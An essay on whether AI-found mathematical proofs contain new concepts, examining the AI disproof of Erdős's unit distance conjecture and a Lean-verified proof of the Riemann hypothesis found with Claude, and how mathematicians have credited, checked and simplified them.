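1. **Find the number systems.** A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich supplies systems with arbitrarily large f in which the prime 101 splits into f pairs. Only seven small primes, from 2 to 17, behave irregularly in them, which keeps the numbers from spreading out too much as f grows.
2. **Produce the directions.** The factors are ideals, which need not correspond to actual numbers. But the choices fall into a limited number of classes, and dividing one choice by another in the same class does give a number, α. Dividing α by its complex conjugate gives a number of length 1.
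3. **Plot the points.** Each number in the system has f complex coordinates. The construction keeps the numbers whose coordinates all lie within a fixed distance of a suitable centre, and plots only the first coordinate.

The result is n points, with n at most A^f, and roughly B^f or more unit distances, for fixed A and B. The number of unit distances is therefore at least about

n^(log B / log A)

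A large enough k makes B greater than A, and the exponent is then greater than 1. In the example Alon and colleagues work out, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture.

### Which parts were new

Most of the ingredients have a history:

| Ingredient | Earlier work |
|---|---|
| Treating a grid as a number system | Erdős's own construction |
| Sorting ideals into classes to produce useful numbers | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one number where this proof needs many |
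| Endless towers of well-behaved number systems | Golod and Shafarevich, with later uses in error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
| Towers in which chosen primes split completely | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, who obtained infinitely many such primes |
| Fixed primes and growing f, applied to points in a plane | None that Alon and colleagues cite |

Will Sawin, one of the nine, explains why the last step was hard to see. The obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose another number system, keep it fixed and add more primes. Every choice of system gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no obvious reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using varying systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but found that prospect intimidating.

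Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the expert needed a hint of k bits and then t units of work, the difficulty would be about 2ᵏ + t, because the expert could instead try all 2ᵏ possible hints. For this proof, one hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another would be to let the number systems grow while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the full list would be fairly short, and shorter than for the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz that nearly solved a related problem about distances. A proof that needed a new concept would probably have a high difficulty on this measure, because the hint would have to include the concept's definition.

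The provenance is clear in this case, for both the model's work and Sawin's. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved only the exposition, with the help of another AI system. Sawin read the model's proof, which used many primes, and saw that one was enough.

Selection effects are harder to judge. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the result does not show how often AI systems have claimed proofs that were wrong. Daniel Litt adds that the best autonomous results have come from running models through whole lists of problems.

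Nobody has reported an earlier disproof that the model could have recalled. But Victor Wang thinks the model's recorded reasoning probably shows it using the work of Hajir and colleagues, and Wood says the model's paper did not properly cite closely related ideas.

The proof therefore contains a new idea but no new kind of object. If an explicit concept is a new move in the language of a problem, whether the proof contains one depends on which field's language is meant. Letting the number system grow was a new move for people who study points in a plane. Arul Shankar notes that fixing a prime and varying the number system is already familiar in parts of number theory, although letting the degree grow as well is much less common. He still credits the model with "original ingenious ideas", and an unfamiliar combination can deserve that description.

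Other mathematicians soon built on the construction in work on the original problem. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised the exponent, and Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) gives the new value as 1.014114. Sawin also examined two related problems and found serious obstacles in both. In the problem of how few different distances n points can have, a factor of size q improves the count by a ratio of only 1 + 1/q, or about 1.01 for q = 101, which is too little to make up for the larger number system. Whether the idea applies more broadly is therefore still in doubt.

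### Counterexamples and the August results

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Gowers (2026) discusses two of them in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* One is the first construction of a non-sofic group, a group whose multiplication cannot be imitated arbitrarily well by shuffling finite sets. The other concerns the smallest number of people needed to guarantee that, however each pair is assigned one of k colours, there are three people whose pairs all have the same colour. That number is 6 for two colours and 17 for three, and the model proved that it grows faster than any exponential function of k.

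Gowers observes that almost all of the most famous problems language models had solved by then, including the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture, were solved by finding counterexamples. He asks whether models are especially good at finding counterexamples.

Even the term "counterexample" is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point N is a sum of three primes. Formally, this refutes the statement that there are exceptions beyond every N, by giving an N with no exceptions beyond it. Yet nobody would call the theorem a counterexample, because the difficulty is in proving the result for large odd numbers, not in choosing N.

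The difference between a proof and a counterexample matters here because a counterexample needs only one object, or one family of objects, with the right properties. A solver may find it by trying many combinations of known material. A proof has to cover every case, including those nobody has imagined, and mathematicians often need new concepts to organise those cases. Gowers at first misheard the news about unit distances as a proof of Erdős's conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, since a proof would have suggested a major new idea.

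This is only a tendency, because describing a counterexample can require a new concept and a long proof may not need one. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the model was not building new branches of mathematics, but it could still have had new ideas about individual problems. Gowers guessed in May that AI would soon be good at formulating definitions and building theories too.

### Program search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, finds constructions by having a language model rewrite programs. An automatic test scores the programs, and the language model then works from the best ones. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. AlphaEvolve selects programs by score alone, so an evaluator can easily see why it chose one. But a high score doesn't explain why the construction works. If the construction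 contains a concept, someone has to extract it from the winning program.

A search of this kind also needs a score that rewards progress, and the number of unit distances in a set of points would not have worked. With an exponent of 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, the extra factor, n raised to the power 6 × 10⁻³⁸, reaches 2 only when the number of points n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. No computer could store such a set, let alone compare it with Erdős's grid. Finding the advantage requires reasoning about the whole family of sets at once, as the OpenAI model did.

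Once people have the idea, they can turn it into a numerical task. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) searches for better numbers in the construction. Program search suits this stage well, but the concepts already exist when it starts.

### How the Riemann hypothesis was proved

Mathematicians first define the Riemann zeta function as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, then extend it to nearly all complex numbers s. Its zeros determine how far the primes deviate from their average distribution. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½.

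On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof also covers the Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of functions similar to the Riemann zeta function. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, only one of which contains comments. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that nobody yet knew why the theorem is true.

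Later expositions make the plan of the proof easier to follow. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) sets out the argument in about 700 pages without relying on the Lean code. The argument concerns a prime remainder, the difference between a weighted count of primes up to x and its expected value. A zero with real part greater than ½ would make this remainder too large at arbitrarily large values of x, so the hypothesis follows if the remainder stays small.

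To do this, the proof applies a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established operation that turns highly symmetrical functions of one kind into functions of another. The proof then bounds the same determinant, which measures the volume spanned by the lifted functions, from above and from below. Together the bounds give

D(A − 3L) ≤ n(A − mP + L) + 2DI

Here P is a scaled version of the prime remainder, m is the number of lifts in the chain, D is the dimension of a space of functions, and n is the dimension of the part that the proof uses. A is a normalising term, while L and I are errors. Because n is at most D and A + L is not negative, the inequality rearranges to

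P ≤ (D/n) × (4L + 2I)/m

The ratio D/n is close to 1, so a longer chain gives a better bound. The proof takes m between √x and 2√x, which gives the square-root accuracy the hypothesis requires.

Alpöge connects this with an older argument by Sergei Stepanov about equations over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d can vanish to order m at no more than d/m points. A polynomial of degree 12, for instance, can vanish to order 3 at most four points. Raising m, known as the multiplicity, therefore improves the bound. Multiplicity normally comes from taking derivatives, but ordinary whole numbers have no obvious derivatives. In the new proof, each theta lift takes the place of one unit of multiplicity.

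The best candidate for a new concept in the proof is the idea of letting the number of theta lifts grow with x and using that number in place of multiplicity. Theta lifts, determinants and Stepanov's method all existed before. The unit distance proof also lets a quantity grow that people had usually kept fixed.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

By his own account, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the corresponding case for the primes. He had also been looking for a suitable determinant. He says that Claude then moved far ahead of him and produced dozens of steps that amazed him, including the suggestion that the chain should have about √x lifts. He knew little of the theory of symmetric functions, on which the later part of the work depends, and he announced the proof before he had mastered the surrounding mathematics.

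On this account, Alpöge wanted a substitute for multiplicity, and Claude came up with the decisive length. It is less clear who first thought of chaining the lifts. Alpöge credits that step to "us", but Claude compiled his timeline afterwards, and in parts of it he paraphrases a summary he did not fully understand. An evaluator would need the complete transcripts to say more. The evidence so far supports joint discovery rather than invention by Claude alone.

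### What mathematicians have singled out

Within a week, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a shortened version of the proof with about 76,000 lines and a more readable one with about 300,000. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version proves exactly the same theorems and passed every check.

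Rubinstein is also writing a guide for readers trained in classical number theory. Its second version has 265 pages and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements that it does not yet prove. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation from a single estimate about primes, which it does not prove either. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* also places the difficulty in one estimate and treats the steps from there to the hypothesis as well understood. So the part people can explain briefly was mostly familiar already.

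These expositions emphasise a method, and none identifies a new definition as the key to the proof. Liu calls the method the "theta-lift determinant strategy" and reports that it has already been used again. On 29 November, Liu and the company AxiomMath independently released proofs of the corresponding hypothesis for two further families of zeta functions. They handled the second family differently, which suggests that the strategy can still work with some changes.

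This uptake is remarkably fast, but the new theorems are closely related to the original. Liu also acknowledges help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with drafting, reasoning and checking. The evidence for a new concept would be stronger if people used growing chains of lifts on a question that is not about the zeros of such functions.

Using the theorem itself is not evidence of this kind. For example, *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that its main result no longer needs its unproved assumption if one accepts the new theorem, but that deduction does not require a theta lift.

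### Searching the code for useful definitions

A definition could be valuable even if no exposition has mentioned it yet. Readers can look for such definitions in the Lean code, which records the ones each step uses. But the size of the code is a poor guide to whether it contains any. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, says that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest built tools, many of them well-established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting unused code would have saved at most about 8%, so Sernau's team had to restructure and rewrite the proof to make it more than 200 times shorter.

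A search could proceed as follows:

1. **List the candidates.** Start with the readable short version and remove every definition that is already in Mathlib.
2. **Measure the saving.** For each remaining definition, apply the compression formula: add up the length it saves in later steps and subtract its own.
3. **Discount bookkeeping.** Abbreviations for long lists of assumptions will score well. A definition that appears in several unrelated parts of the argument, or in theorems that do not mention it in their statements, is a better candidate.
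4. **Compare versions.** A definition that appears in the original, in Sernau's rewriting and in Liu's text probably matters to the argument. One that appears only in the rewriting may be useful, but it is not evidence about what Alpöge and Claude had formed by 20 November.
5. **Remove what is old.** Specialists and searches by meaning can identify standard definitions that Mathlib happened to lack.
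6. **Test the survivors.** Ask a prover to find the later steps again without the definition, and compare the cost.

Liu's text shows why standard definitions have to be removed from a ranking by saved length. It uses Cov(y) ≤ c to mean that a certain determinant is at most eᶜ under every permitted change of coordinates. The abbreviation saves space throughout the proof, so the ranking might put it near the top. A specialist would remove it because the quantity is a covolume, a standard measure of the spacing of a lattice.

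*The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* offers an interactive map that shows which files have the most dependents. The map is only a starting point, because one file may contain a vital definition next to a dozen trivial ones, and importing a file does not mean using everything in it.

The unit distance proof would be far easier to search. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes only two earlier results, both about towers of number systems.

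### Whether an unread proof can contain a concept

Some philosophers and mathematicians think a proof achieves little if nobody understands it. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and understand. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, but a program can now check a formal proof even if nobody grasps those ideas.

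The unit distance proof meets this standard. Litt quickly convinced himself that it was correct and found it both natural and clever. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not meet the standard on 20 November but came closer once Liu and others had written about it, even though the argument that Claude and Alpöge found had not changed. The standard therefore measures how far an idea has spread and cannot show whether the idea was in the code from the start.

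The opposite view is that a proof settling such a famous problem must contain new ideas, whether or not anyone has read it. The argument is that experts had known the existing ideas for decades and had failed to solve the problem with them. The Lean and Mathlib communities referred to "the new ideas in this proof" only a day after its release, when few people can have understood much of it.

The unit distance problem shows the weakness of that reasoning. Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample if it had put similar effort into looking for one. Thomas Bloom says that one person would have needed time for the problem, willingness to doubt Erdős, faith in other number systems and knowledge of the relevant theory. The problem may have remained open because few people, if any, met all four conditions.

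The reasoning is more persuasive for the Riemann hypothesis, because so many specialists had tried so many approaches. Even so, they may have been missing a connection between known theories rather than a new concept. For *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof covered 12 fields, and 29% of its links joined different fields, more than in any of the other four. Zador compares the approach to a chess computer's deep search and says that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He is not a mathematician, and the sorting relied on the names of files and results, so the figures are rough. They are consistent with a proof that combines known theories from many fields, but they could not show whether it contains a new concept within one field.

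Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, takes a position between these two. He holds that the main value of a solution is the understanding it provides, and that writing down an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all". Yet he accepts that an AI solution may contain important new ideas buried under needless complications. Somebody then has to extract them, and mathematicians currently give little credit for that work. The original Riemann code fits this description well, but the unit distance proof does not. Cohn's view also explains why the lack of a famous definition from the Riemann proof after two weeks is only weak evidence that it contains no new concepts. Mathematicians have only started to extract its ideas, and they have many other papers to work through. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October alone, according to Xena's *…and the proof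 is checked in Lean* (2026).

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides the process into five stages. In the last, which he calls canonicalisation, mathematicians give a result its "right proof rather than its first proof" and make it part of the standard theory. He considers this the slowest stage and the most valuable. Writing in August, he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. The two cases have progressed as follows:

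| Stage | Unit distances | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a proof | May 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
| Verifying it | Mathematicians in May, followed by Lean versions | Several proof checkers by 21 November |
| Explaining it | A few pages by Alon and colleagues | About 700 pages by Liu, and an unfinished guide by Rubinstein |
| Digesting it | Sawin's simpler construction and better exponent | Sernau's shorter version and the extensions of 29 November |
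| Making it standard | Not yet | Not yet |

Credit is harder to assign because new concepts often appear in the later stages of work on a proof, as Lakatos found with Euler's formula. Sawin's single prime is simpler than the model's many primes, and a textbook would probably use his version. Holtz has restated the missing estimate in a form that does not depend on a choice of coordinates, and mathematicians often arrive at good definitions this way. If such work produces a named concept, that concept may owe a great deal to the original proof even though it did not appear there, and any account of who formed it will have to include the rewriting.
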